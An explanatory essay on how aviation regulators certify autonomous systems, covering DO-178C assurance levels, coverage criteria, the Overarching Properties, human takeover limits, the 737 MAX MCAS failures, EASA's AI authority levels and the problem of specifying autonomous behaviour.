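# Proving that an autonomous system will do what it is said to do

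## What a certifying agency asks for, and why a promise is not enough

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, that chooses its own actions towards a goal without a human deciding each one. An autopilot that only holds a heading is automated rather than autonomous, because it repeats a fixed routine. Rouff and Watkins (2022), in *Assured Autonomy Survey*, make much the same distinction, though they acknowledge that practitioners disagree about exactly where the line falls. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. For civil aircraft, that body is a public agency, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in most of Europe.

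The example from here on is an uncrewed freight aircraft that weighs several hundred kilograms, has a pilot on the ground, and flies in the same airspace as airliners. The rules of the air require whoever flies an aircraft to "see and avoid" other traffic. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, attribute much of the difficulty with such aircraft to existing rules that assume a pilot on board. A remote pilot may notice a conflict too late or lose the radio link. The on-board software then has to find the other aircraft, judge whether the paths conflict, and turn or climb if they do.

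The developer starts by writing a specification, which states what the system must and must not do. One requirement might be that the aircraft begin an avoiding manoeuvre at least 30 seconds before the predicted closest approach, and another that it not descend below 150 metres during the manoeuvre. Verification checks that the system meets these requirements, and validation checks that the requirements are right for the intended use. An aircraft that always turns 30 seconds ahead would pass verification even if that were too late to avoid a fast jet. Validation should catch that error in the requirement.

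Traceability is the documented link from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. The operational design domain is the declared set of conditions in which the system should work. For the freight aircraft, this might mean daylight, no icing, and traffic that broadcasts its position. A glider that broadcasts nothing falls outside that domain, so an agency can't use evidence gathered inside it to judge how the aircraft would handle the glider. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants early on where the domain's boundaries lie and what the system should not be used for.

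Agencies want a demonstration that the aircraft will avoid traffic, even when they do not doubt that the developer sincerely believes it will. The people at risk cannot check for themselves. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observe that few drivers know how the brake pedal of a modern car affects its speed, and passengers on an airliner know still less about the software of a freight aircraft nearby. The developer has spent money on the project for years and earns nothing until approval, so its word would carry limited weight even if every engineer were scrupulous. The maker of a phone application can release it and fix faults as users complain, but finding faults in collision avoidance that way would kill people.

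The agency needs a level of risk that society will accept and some way to tell whether a design meets it. It does not demand perfect safety, which Patchett and colleagues regard as unachievable or at least very expensive. In 2015 they described an impasse over uncrewed aircraft. Designers wanted clear rules before they built anything, while regulators wanted to examine a finished system before they wrote the rules.

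### From hazard to probability target

Exact rules exist for crewed airliners. Section 25.1309 of the American airworthiness rules, which has a European counterpart with the same number, requires failures with worse consequences to be less likely. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to show that a design complies.

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and ask what would happen if each went wrong. Patchett and colleagues give the usual questions, which are whether the system could perform the function when it should not, fail to perform it when it should, or perform it incorrectly. For the freight aircraft, these failures would be turning when there is no traffic, not turning when an airliner approaches, and turning towards the airliner. A needless turn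 in an empty sky may only waste fuel, but the same turn beside another aircraft could cause the accident the function is meant to prevent. The assessment rests on judgement, and the FAA asks for experienced engineers and early contact with the agency so that no failure is overlooked.

Each failure condition then receives a severity class, and the class fixes how often the condition may occur.

| Severity class | Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
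|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

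The classes need some adapting for an uncrewed aircraft. Rule 1309 exists mainly to keep passenger aircraft flying or to land them safely, as Patchett and colleagues note, whereas a designer may intend an uncrewed aircraft to crash harmlessly in an emergency. Losing the freight aircraft over an empty field would then be tolerable, but hitting the airliner would still be catastrophic, so the avoidance function must meet the strictest target in the table.

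The limits are averages over a whole fleet. Engineers estimate how many times a condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If 500 freight aircraft each fly 40,000 hours, the fleet flies 20 million hours. At one in a billion per flight hour, the chance that a given catastrophic condition ever occurs in the fleet is about 2 per cent. This is roughly what the FAA means by "extremely improbable", its term for a condition that nobody expects to see during the operational life of the type.

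The figure of one in a billion per flight hour rests partly on guesswork. In the 1960s the British regulator, preparing to certify Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. All system failures together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up the risk from every hazard proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion. The FAA has kept the resulting numbers because airliners have been acceptably safe in service under them.

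Meeting the number is not enough either. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however rare that failure is, and the FAA will reject a calculation of one in a billion if experience indicates that the condition can occur. According to the circular, data on component failures are seldom precise, and a result within a factor of three of the catastrophic limit is close enough.

The last step concerns mistakes in the design. Probability arithmetic suits parts that break at random and have a record of doing so, such as pumps and relays, but not errors in code. Engineers used to find such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, and they still can for simple equipment. The FAA considers exhaustive testing of complex systems either impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. The applicant may instead use development assurance,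 which means planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the possible harm determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorous that work must be.

### What DO-178C requires at each level

The accepted guide for software is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, each with a list of objectives that the developer must be able to show have been met, for example that the requirements are accurate and consistent or that the tests cover every requirement.

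| Level | Worst failure to which the software could contribute | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | As B, plus every condition within a decision |

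At Level D, the developer plans the work, writes high-level requirements, tests the program against them and keeps its versions under control. Nobody has to examine the inside of the program. The largest step comes at Level C, where the developer must also write and review detailed requirements and review the source code. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, but it requires independence for twelve more, meaning that a tool or someone other than the author must make the check. Independence matters because people checking their own work tend to read what they meant rather than what they wrote.

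Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. Suppose the freight aircraft should turn if another aircraft is close and closing, or if a controller orders a turn, but the programmer mistakenly writes "close or closing". A single test with traffic both close and closing runs the statement that starts the turn, so it achieves statement coverage, and the program passes. Decision coverage requires the whole decision to come out both true and false. Adding a test with no traffic and no order achieves that, and the faulty program still passes.

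The Level A criterion, which engineers call modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. Four tests are enough here:

| Traffic close | Traffic closing | Controller's order | Correct result | Result of the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Turn | Turn |
| No | Yes | No | No turn | Turn |
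| Yes | No | No | No turn | Turn |
| Yes | No | Yes | Turn | Turn |

The second and third tests expose the mistake. Trying every combination would take eight tests, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but can need as few as eleven tests under this criterion. The criterion cannot reveal that the specification left something out, such as traffic that approaches from below.

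Traceability links these pieces. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the rule that developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by test that it satisfies each one. Under DO-178C, the links run from system requirements to software requirements, then to detailed requirements and source code, with tests attached to the requirements. A reviewer can trace the 30-second rule to the lines that compute the closest approach, or start from a puzzling line of code and look for the requirement behind it. Developers must also base the tests on the requirements. If those tests leave some code unexercised, the developer must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

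All this is expensive, especially at Level A. Patchett and colleagues write that designers reduce the burden by building a critical function two or three times in very different ways and keeping the versions physically apart, so that one fault cannot disable them all.

DO-178C explicitly warns against treating a software level as a failure rate, so Level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can work out a failure rate for relays, which wear out, from the records of thousands of them. Software does not wear out. A fault is present from the first flight and stays hidden until particular inputs trigger it, so the frequency of failure depends on the traffic the aircraft meets. No test programme runs long enough to observe a rate of one failure in a billion hours directly. When engineers add up the probability of a missed manoeuvre, they have defensible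 numbers for the radar and the processor, but only a software level for the program that runs on the processor.

### Process evidence and the Overarching Properties

There is a standing objection to that letter. Many of the objectives in DO-178C concern the way people worked: what they planned, who reviewed it, which records they kept. This process evidence bears only indirectly on the behaviour of the finished aircraft, because a disciplined team can still build the wrong thing. Product evidence concerns the system itself. The division is less clean than critics sometimes suggest, because the results of tests at Level A are evidence about the actual code. But the inference from "the team met 71 objectives" to "this software may perform a function whose failure would kill people" has had little empirical study. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that little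 is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what working would mean.

Defenders of the current methods usually point to their record. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, Holloway (2019) concedes that nobody has ever demonstrated in the abstract that these methods suffice, but says they have a long and impressive history of sufficing in practice. This is a serious reply, since airliners depend heavily on software and are very safe. But the record doesn't show how much of that safety came from the standard, because the same aircraft also had duplicated equipment, cautious designers and trained pilots who could take over in unusual situations. The freight aircraft has no pilot on board, so it lacks a protection that helped produce part of that record.

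Holloway's NASA memorandum explains an attempt to state certification requirements in terms of the product. In December 2015, the FAA convened a workshop to reduce the many objectives for systems, software and hardware to a few general ones. The group that grew out of the workshop settled on three Overarching Properties. A product that has all three should be safe to approve.

- **Intent.** The record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the people with a stake in it want, including whatever the regulations and the safety assessment require. For the freight aircraft, 30 seconds must be the right figure, and nothing important may be missing.
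- **Correctness.** The product does what that record prescribes, under all foreseeable operating conditions, abnormal ones included.
- **Innocuity.** Any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety. If the team reuses a navigation package that contains a landing routine it does not need, it must show that the routine can do no harm.

Intent is close to validation and Correctness to verification. The Properties let the applicant choose the means, and Holloway insists that the new path supplements the old one, so someone who prefers DO-178C may keep using it. He is equally clear that process evidence is still needed. In a thought experiment, he imagines an oracle that always answers truthfully whether a product has the three properties. An agency with such an oracle would not need to know how the applicant built the product. Because agencies have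 no such oracle, they cannot be certain that a product has the properties, and the applicant must still define a process, follow it, and match the rigour of the evidence for Intent to the assurance level.

Judging whether a product has the properties was harder than stating them. The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 looking for evaluation criteria, but European case studies found the criteria deficient. The group then turned to explicit arguments, in which the applicant sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that the product has each property. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to writing and assessing them. Such arguments are closely related to the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

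It also remains an assumption that three properties are enough. Supporters challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. This gives the assumption only limited support, because almost any flaw a doubter might name already counts as a failure of Intent, which covers everything the regulations and the safety assessment require.

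Experience since then is mixed. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, list more than a dozen trials, some with components that learned their behaviour from data. In one, a neural network monitored the health of an aircraft battery. The analysts could establish Innocuity but could not fully show Intent or Correctness because of doubts about how well the data represented real use. In another, on collision avoidance, the argument combined mathematical proof with safety nets that act during flight. Daw and Holloway conclude that real and realistic projects are using the Properties successfully. However, several of the trials are demonstrators or look back at existing systems, and Holloway helped to create the Properties. The trials are decent evidence that engineers can organise an argument around the Properties and find gaps by doing so, but much weaker evidence that an agency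 would approve an aircraft based on such an argument.

The Properties also rest on the premise that the people with a stake in the product know enough to express the behaviour they want. An applicant has to state this premise but need not justify it. It is a reasonable assumption for a pump controller. The developer of the freight aircraft, however, would have to say in advance what the aircraft should do in every kind of encounter with other traffic, including encounters that nobody has yet described.

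## How the required evidence grows with the authority given to the machine

An airline pilot who notices the autopilot turning the wrong way can disconnect it and fly by hand. EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* (2021), a memorandum on equipment for small aircraft, explains that engineers consider how crews use a system and what might soften a failure before they settle its severity class. A wrong turn therefore gets a milder class when a pilot would catch it than when nobody is there to do so.

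Authority is the range of decisions and actions a machine may take without human approval. The developer of the freight aircraft wants its software to turn or climb without waiting for the pilot on the ground. As the software does more alone, people can correct fewer of its mistakes, so the developer has to show that it makes them rarely enough or corrects them itself.

### What a pilot is worth in the calculation

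Suppose that the avoidance function sometimes malfunctions in traffic, and that a pilot recovers from 99 of every 100 malfunctions. Only the hundredth ends in a collision. To keep collisions to one in a billion flight hours, the function itself may malfunction once in 10 million hours:

1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Without the pilot, every malfunction ends in a collision, so the function's malfunction rate can be no higher than one in a billion, which is a hundred times stricter. With a pilot who recovered from only 90 in 100 malfunctions, the limit would be one in 100 million.

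The limit on how often catastrophic failures may occur is a hundred times stricter than the limit for hazardous ones. Removing a pilot who catches 99 in 100 failures therefore has the same effect as moving the function from hazardous to catastrophic, and its software from Level B to Level A.

Moving from advice to control can greatly increase the evidence required. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a function from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude. It uses a small neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Collins chose it as a trial case for the FAA and classified it at Level D because it only advises the pilot, who always decides. If the same network commanded the climb with nobody checking, a bad output could send the aircraft across another's path.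 Engineers would then have to reassess the hazard, and might well assign Level A even though the network had not changed.

### Why people are weaker safeguards than this assumes

The calculation treats human recovery as a fixed figure that does not depend on what went wrong. Neither assumption holds up well.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car at motorway speed, with no emergency. They took from about 2 to about 26 seconds. These times do not carry over directly to remote pilots, who have different training and a different task. The spread is still worrying because safety depends on the slowest responses, which an average hides. If the freight aircraft fails to begin its turn 30 seconds before the closest approach, a pilot who then takes 26 seconds to respond has only about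 4 seconds left to turn it.

People also monitor reliable machines poorly. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do flight-like tasks while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability noticed only about a third of its misses, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability noticed about four-fifths. People caught nearly all the misses when monitoring was their only task, so the lapses came from having other work to do and little reason to suspect the system, conditions much like those in a cockpit.

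That system failed far more often than certified equipment does. A pilot might fly 20,000 hours in a career, so if a malfunction occurs once in 10 million hours, only about one pilot in 500 would ever encounter it. That pilot would have practised the recovery only in a simulator, if at all. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge described how designers automate the routine work and leave people the rare and difficult cases, without the daily practice that would have prepared them.

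Rivera and Dietrich (2020), in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, conclude that handing a failing system back to a pilot is not a robust approach. They prefer a machine that detects when it is degraded and switches to a simpler mode in which it can land. Their paper is an opinion essay in favour of more autonomy, but EASA, which wants to keep people involved, also doubts that a human can be relied on as the fallback. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human can realistically do what the applicant expects when things go wrong.

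Dependence between the malfunction and the recovery does more damage to the calculation than a poor recovery rate. Suppose that one malfunction in ten comes from a faulty sensor that also feeds the pilot's display, and that pilots recover from only half of these. They still recover from 99 in 100 of the others. The rate of collisions is then

1/10,000,000 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 5.9 in a billion

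or nearly six times the limit. An analyst who had measured recovery only on isolated malfunctions would have calculated one in a billion and approved the design.

Sometimes the human makes the mistake. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet converged over Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner's collision-avoidance equipment instructed its crew to climb, but the air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended, and so did the cargo jet, following its own equipment's instructions. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Removing the human therefore removes a source of accidents as well as a safeguard. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often people correct the machine and how often they wrongly override it. Incident records capture the corrections poorly, because a successful one may leave nothing to report.

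### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two accidents show what happens when a function gains authority but its hazard assessment is not updated to match. Boeing gave the 737 MAX the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the first design, it acted only in tight, fast manoeuvres, when sensors reported both a steep angle to the airflow and a high load on the airframe. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

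Flight tests in 2016 then revealed a handling problem at low speed, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the load condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again a few seconds later. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger this whole sequence.

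Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that this class depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise the stabiliser's movement, pull back on the controls and trim against it straight away. Boeing tested the assumption by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In flight, the faulty sensor also triggered a false stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews who met the failure had much more to deal with than the pilots in the simulator.

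*The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA still listed the limit of 0.6 degrees. Later that year, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that no certification document presented MCAS as one complete function. Because the engineers had not classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not stop them from relying on one sensor.

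A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The same fault had occurred on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, when a crew with a third pilot in the cockpit regained control by switching off the stabiliser motor. Crews therefore recovered from one of the three known events. Three events are too few to estimate a rate, but they cast serious doubt on the assumption that crews would recover dependably. The pilots could override MCAS, and in that sense they had the final say, but Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual, so the first crews did not know what they had to override.

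### EASA's levels

Nobody thought of MCAS as autonomous. It followed a short fixed rule, and changing a number increased its authority. For AI systems, EASA makes authority explicit from the start and sorts applications into four levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an essay from June 2026 on the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, sets out the finer divisions.

| Level | What the software does | What the human does |
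|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Selects and carries out actions towards the person's goal | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 2B | Works with a person on a shared goal | Shares the task, can override, and stays mainly responsible |
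| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Stands by at a distance and steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

At Level 1B, the freight aircraft's software would suggest a turn to the pilot on the ground. The developer would have to show that the suggestions are good and that the pilot can understand them quickly enough to use them. Bezzecchi and colleagues consider this kind of explanation especially critical at Levels 1 and 2, where people act on the output or supervise it.

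At Level 2, the aircraft turns by itself and the pilot may cancel the turn. The evidence now has to cover the advice, the turn and the pilot's means of stopping the turn. EASA lists alerting, override, recovery and training among the things that make a human role workable. Its 2024 guidance, which covered nothing above Level 2, had already named the sharing of operational authority between people and software as a challenge.

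At Level 3A, nobody watches continuously. The software would have to recognise that it needs help, alert the pilot over the radio link, and keep the aircraft safe while the pilot works out what is happening. A developer could test each of these separately and still miss the case in which heavy interference both confuses the sensors and blocks the alert. At Level 3B, the developer no longer has to prove anything about a pilot, but the aircraft must itself handle every failure that a pilot would have handled. A developer therefore has to prove more about the machine at each higher level, but has to prove the most about the human in the middle of the scale, where safety depends on a handover.

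In June, EASA (2026) published the latest guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence, and opened it for comment until 12 August. It is the first issue to address Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two ways of supervising such operations. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system replaces that person, which is a form of run-time monitoring.

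None of this is law yet. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency's first proposed regulation covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on it. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a Spanish flying school, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. This is a second-hand account of a forecast, and the forecast may change.

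A separate restriction depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at assurance Levels A and B, which cover components whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Even with a pilot supervising it, a neural network that steered the freight aircraft away from traffic would not be accepted if engineers still judged its failure to be that serious.

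### The driving levels

J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, is a better-known scale for road vehicles. It divides driving into tasks and defines each level by who performs them.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | When the automation cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
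| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver, on request |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, wherever a person could drive | Car | Car |

Levels 3 and 4 apply only within a declared operational design domain. J3016 is a vocabulary and contains no tests or failure limits, so a manufacturer cannot pass Level 4. The required evidence still changes with the level, because the manufacturer can no longer rely on the driver for each responsibility that moves to the car. If a Level 2 car fails to see a stationary lorry, the manufacturer can answer that the driver should have been watching. It then needs evidence that drivers do watch, which the monitoring experiments make it hard to assume. At Level 3 the manufacturer cannot give that answer, because the car has to detect the lorry and ask the driver for help early enough.

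Under United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. A severe failure or imminent danger can shorten the wait. The car must also check that the driver is available. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have missed a 10-second deadline, so the regulation has to require the stop as well as the request.

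At Level 4 the manufacturer must show that the car can always reach a reasonably safe condition on its own, such as a stop at the roadside. An aircraft cannot pull over to a roadside, as Rivera and Dietrich point out, and landing is harder than stopping. Level 5 removes the declared domain, so testers no longer have a boundary for deciding which roads and weather to sample.

### Credit for a net safety benefit

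EASA also has a policy for reducing the required evidence. Safety assessment has traditionally covered what happens when equipment fails, but not the accidents it prevents while it works. If pilots of a type of small helicopter lost control once every 100,000 flight hours, a device that prevented half of these accidents and caused one every 10 million hours would prevent fifty for each one it caused. If certification made the device too expensive to install, none of those fifty would be prevented.

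EASA's 2021 policy lets an applicant ask for an assurance level one step lower, but the severity class and the permitted failure rate do not change. Moving from Level B to Level C mainly removes the need for independent checks. The policy covers single-engine aeroplanes and small helicopters of certain classes, and the equipment must address a known safety concern without giving the aircraft new operational capabilities. EASA never accepts Level D for a catastrophic failure. It considers judgements of benefit somewhat subjective, so a dedicated board makes them case by case.

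Proposed Issue 03 appears to extend the idea to artificial intelligence. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an EASA board could grant a one-level reduction to a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a fixed minimum. The freight aircraft's avoidance function would not qualify, since its failure could destroy an airliner. A system that warned the ground pilot of ice on the wings might qualify, if its failures were less serious.

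The idea is awkward because the applicant must demonstrate the benefit before the system has flown much, and in return may produce less evidence about how the system was built. According to the same essay, EASA would also let developers gather data in "shadow operations". That data could improve the estimate of the benefit, but it wouldn't show how a crew would behave when relying on the system, since a crew being shadowed doesn't rely on it.

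### The pilots' objection

Pilots' associations would keep AI well below Level 3. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out their position in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* in December 2025, before Proposed Issue 03 appeared. They hold that an AI system should only present options, with the reasons for them and its level of confidence. The pilot should choose among the options, start any action, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. ECA later told Halldale that rules should not appear to grant AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings.

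The associations argue that a pilot who answers for the outcome needs matching control, and that sharing decisions might tempt people to act so as to shift the blame. They also argue that in unexpected situations an experienced pilot may improvise, while software may stop responding at the edge of its operational design domain or invent a solution without any sign that it has done so. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that they see an EASA-commissioned study on smaller flight-deck crews as a clear sign that flying with one pilot is not ready.

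Pilots have jobs at stake, but that does not make them wrong. Their point about responsibility is good, and EASA also asks authorities who remains responsible under advanced automation. Their demand that software only offer options is weaker, because it assumes that a person will be present and quick enough to choose. The freight aircraft needs authority to act when its pilot is out of contact. An override is also of little use to a crew that does not understand the system, as the MCAS crews found.

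ECA and IFALPA also insist that regulators hold AI to the same standard as any other aircraft system. The credit for net safety benefit is consistent with this, because EASA gives it for reducing accidents, whatever the technology, and has offered it to conventional equipment since 2021.

### Whether harm or autonomy should set the burden

A rival view holds that levels of autonomy are a distraction and that potential harm alone should decide how much evidence a system needs. Rivera and Dietrich describe a similar framework from the standards body ASTM, which judges each function an aircraft might automate by its risks and benefits instead of assigning a level of autonomy to the whole vehicle. For example, an aircraft might take off and land by itself while a pilot controls its heading, speed and altitude in between.

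There are good reasons to base the required evidence on the harm a machine could do rather than on its autonomy. A machine that sorts seeds without supervision is highly autonomous but needs little evidence. MCAS would have ranked low on any scale of autonomy, but an honest estimate of harm would have shown that it could bring down an airliner. The levels in J3016 don't measure potential harm either. A Level 4 shuttle moving slowly around a campus can do less damage than a Level 2 car at 130 kilometres an hour.

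But autonomy still affects the estimate of harm, because engineers cannot say how bad a failure would be until they know whether someone could step in. The altitude adviser belongs at Level D only while a pilot decides. EASA therefore uses both measures. It told Halldale that it classifies AI systems by authority and adjusts the requirements by safety impact, and its September paper ties assurance effort to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. A software tool may need no qualification if someone checks its output fully and independently, but it does need qualification if people use that output unchecked in safety-related work.

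The clearest case of a rule triggered by authority itself is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement in deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon, so a person need not approve every shot.

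The evidence requirements are demanding but set no numerical threshold such as one in a billion. The developer must verify and validate hardware and software and test the weapon realistically, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intends, or break off or request operator input. Changes after operational testing require further testing. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles.

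Under these rules, a small drone that picks its own targets needs the senior review, while a much larger bomb that an operator aims at a chosen target does not. This distinction makes sense if the decision to kill needs an accountable person behind it, however accurate the weapon is, but not if potential harm is the only measure. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong raises a milder form of this concern about civil aviation, arguing that certifying air taxis will not be enough unless rules also settle what authority the machines have and who is accountable for the harm they do.

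The harm a machine could cause is the better guide to how strict the evidence must be, while its authority is the better guide to how much of that evidence must concern the machine. An estimate of harm also says little about how much behaviour the developer has to account for. Software that only turns a freight aircraft away from traffic has the same worst outcome, a collision, as software that plans and flies the whole journey. But the second also makes hundreds of choices about weather, fuel, routes and places to land that a pilot used to make, and somebody has to state the right choice for each.

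## Why autonomous behaviour is harder to specify and to check

Under the American rules of the air, a pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear" of it. The rules do not define the phrase, because a pilot can look out of the window and judge, but software needs a numerical definition. RTCA, which publishes DO-178C, provided one for large uncrewed aircraft in 2017 in a standard called DO-365. Two aircraft en route are no longer well clear if they are within 450 feet (about 140 metres) of each other in height, on course to pass within 4,000 feet (about 1,200 metres) horizontally, and roughly 35 seconds or less from their closest approach. A developer can test a program against that definition, but it covers only one phrase in one rule.

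Fisher and colleagues trace the gap to the way engineers have always described systems with people in them. Engineers assume that a trained pilot or driver will behave professionally, and no requirement spells out what that means. When software takes over the job, no document describes the job, so verifiers have nothing to check the software against. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American workshops, calls the lack of clear and usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

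A program can also meet a requirement in a useless way. Air traffic control software could prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft, so Fisher and colleagues want regulators to state how much traffic such a system must handle. The freight aircraft's requirements have the same flaw. It must begin its manoeuvre 30 seconds ahead and stay above 150 metres while manoeuvring, but an aircraft that never takes off violates neither requirement. The specification must also forbid actions no pilot would consider, such as turning into a thunderstorm to avoid a glider.

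Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from how authorities license people. An examiner checks a pilot's physical skill, knowledge of the rules and sense of which rules matter most, and a developer could turn each of these into requirements. The examinations themselves transfer badly to software. A written exam tests understanding partly because people cannot memorise every answer, whereas software can. Examiners also do not test for common sense or the wish to stay alive, because they assume every candidate has both.

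### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers to identify what a specification must contain. The Reactions layer consists of fast feedback loops, like those in an autopilot that holds a heading. The Rules layer contains explicit statements of required behaviour, such as the rules of the air. The Principles layer, which corresponds to what pilots call airmanship, deals with situations that the rules do not cover or in which obeying them would do harm.

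Suppose the freight aircraft loses its engine near a town, and the only empty ground within reach lies behind a geofence, a boundary that its software must not cross. Fisher and colleagues use much the same case to show that a remote operator has to understand that it is better to warn air traffic control and cross the boundary than to respect it and crash among people. The Reactions layer keeps the wings level, the Rules layer contains the ban on crossing, and only the Principles layer can justify breaking that ban.

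The division helps because developers can match the evidence to the layer. They can test feedback loops with the established methods of control engineering and compare rule-following with the written rules. If the program represents its reasons explicitly, they may also be able to prove properties of its decisions. The specification gap is widest in the Principles layer, where somebody has to rank one duty above another before the aircraft flies. Fisher and colleagues set aside the question of what makes a decision good. They note that German law, when they wrote, did not let a driver exceed the speed limit even to save a life, so a developer cannot simply write down what seems humane. The framework is more useful for finding gaps in a specification than for filling them. Fisher and colleagues illustrate it with examples from seven fields, but do not use it to take a system through certification.

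### More situations than anyone can list

Suppose that the freight aircraft's developer describes each encounter by ten conditions, such as visibility, wind, cloud and the angle of the sun, and allows each condition five values. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Running 9.8 million combinations of conditions one after another, at one simulated minute each, would take more than 18 years. Adding another aircraft, described by five more conditions such as its bearing, height and speed, raises the total to about 30 billion combinations, and a third aircraft raises it to about 95 trillion. Each combination describes only a single moment. If another pilot can do any of five things at each of ten later moments, each combination can develop in 9.8 million ways.

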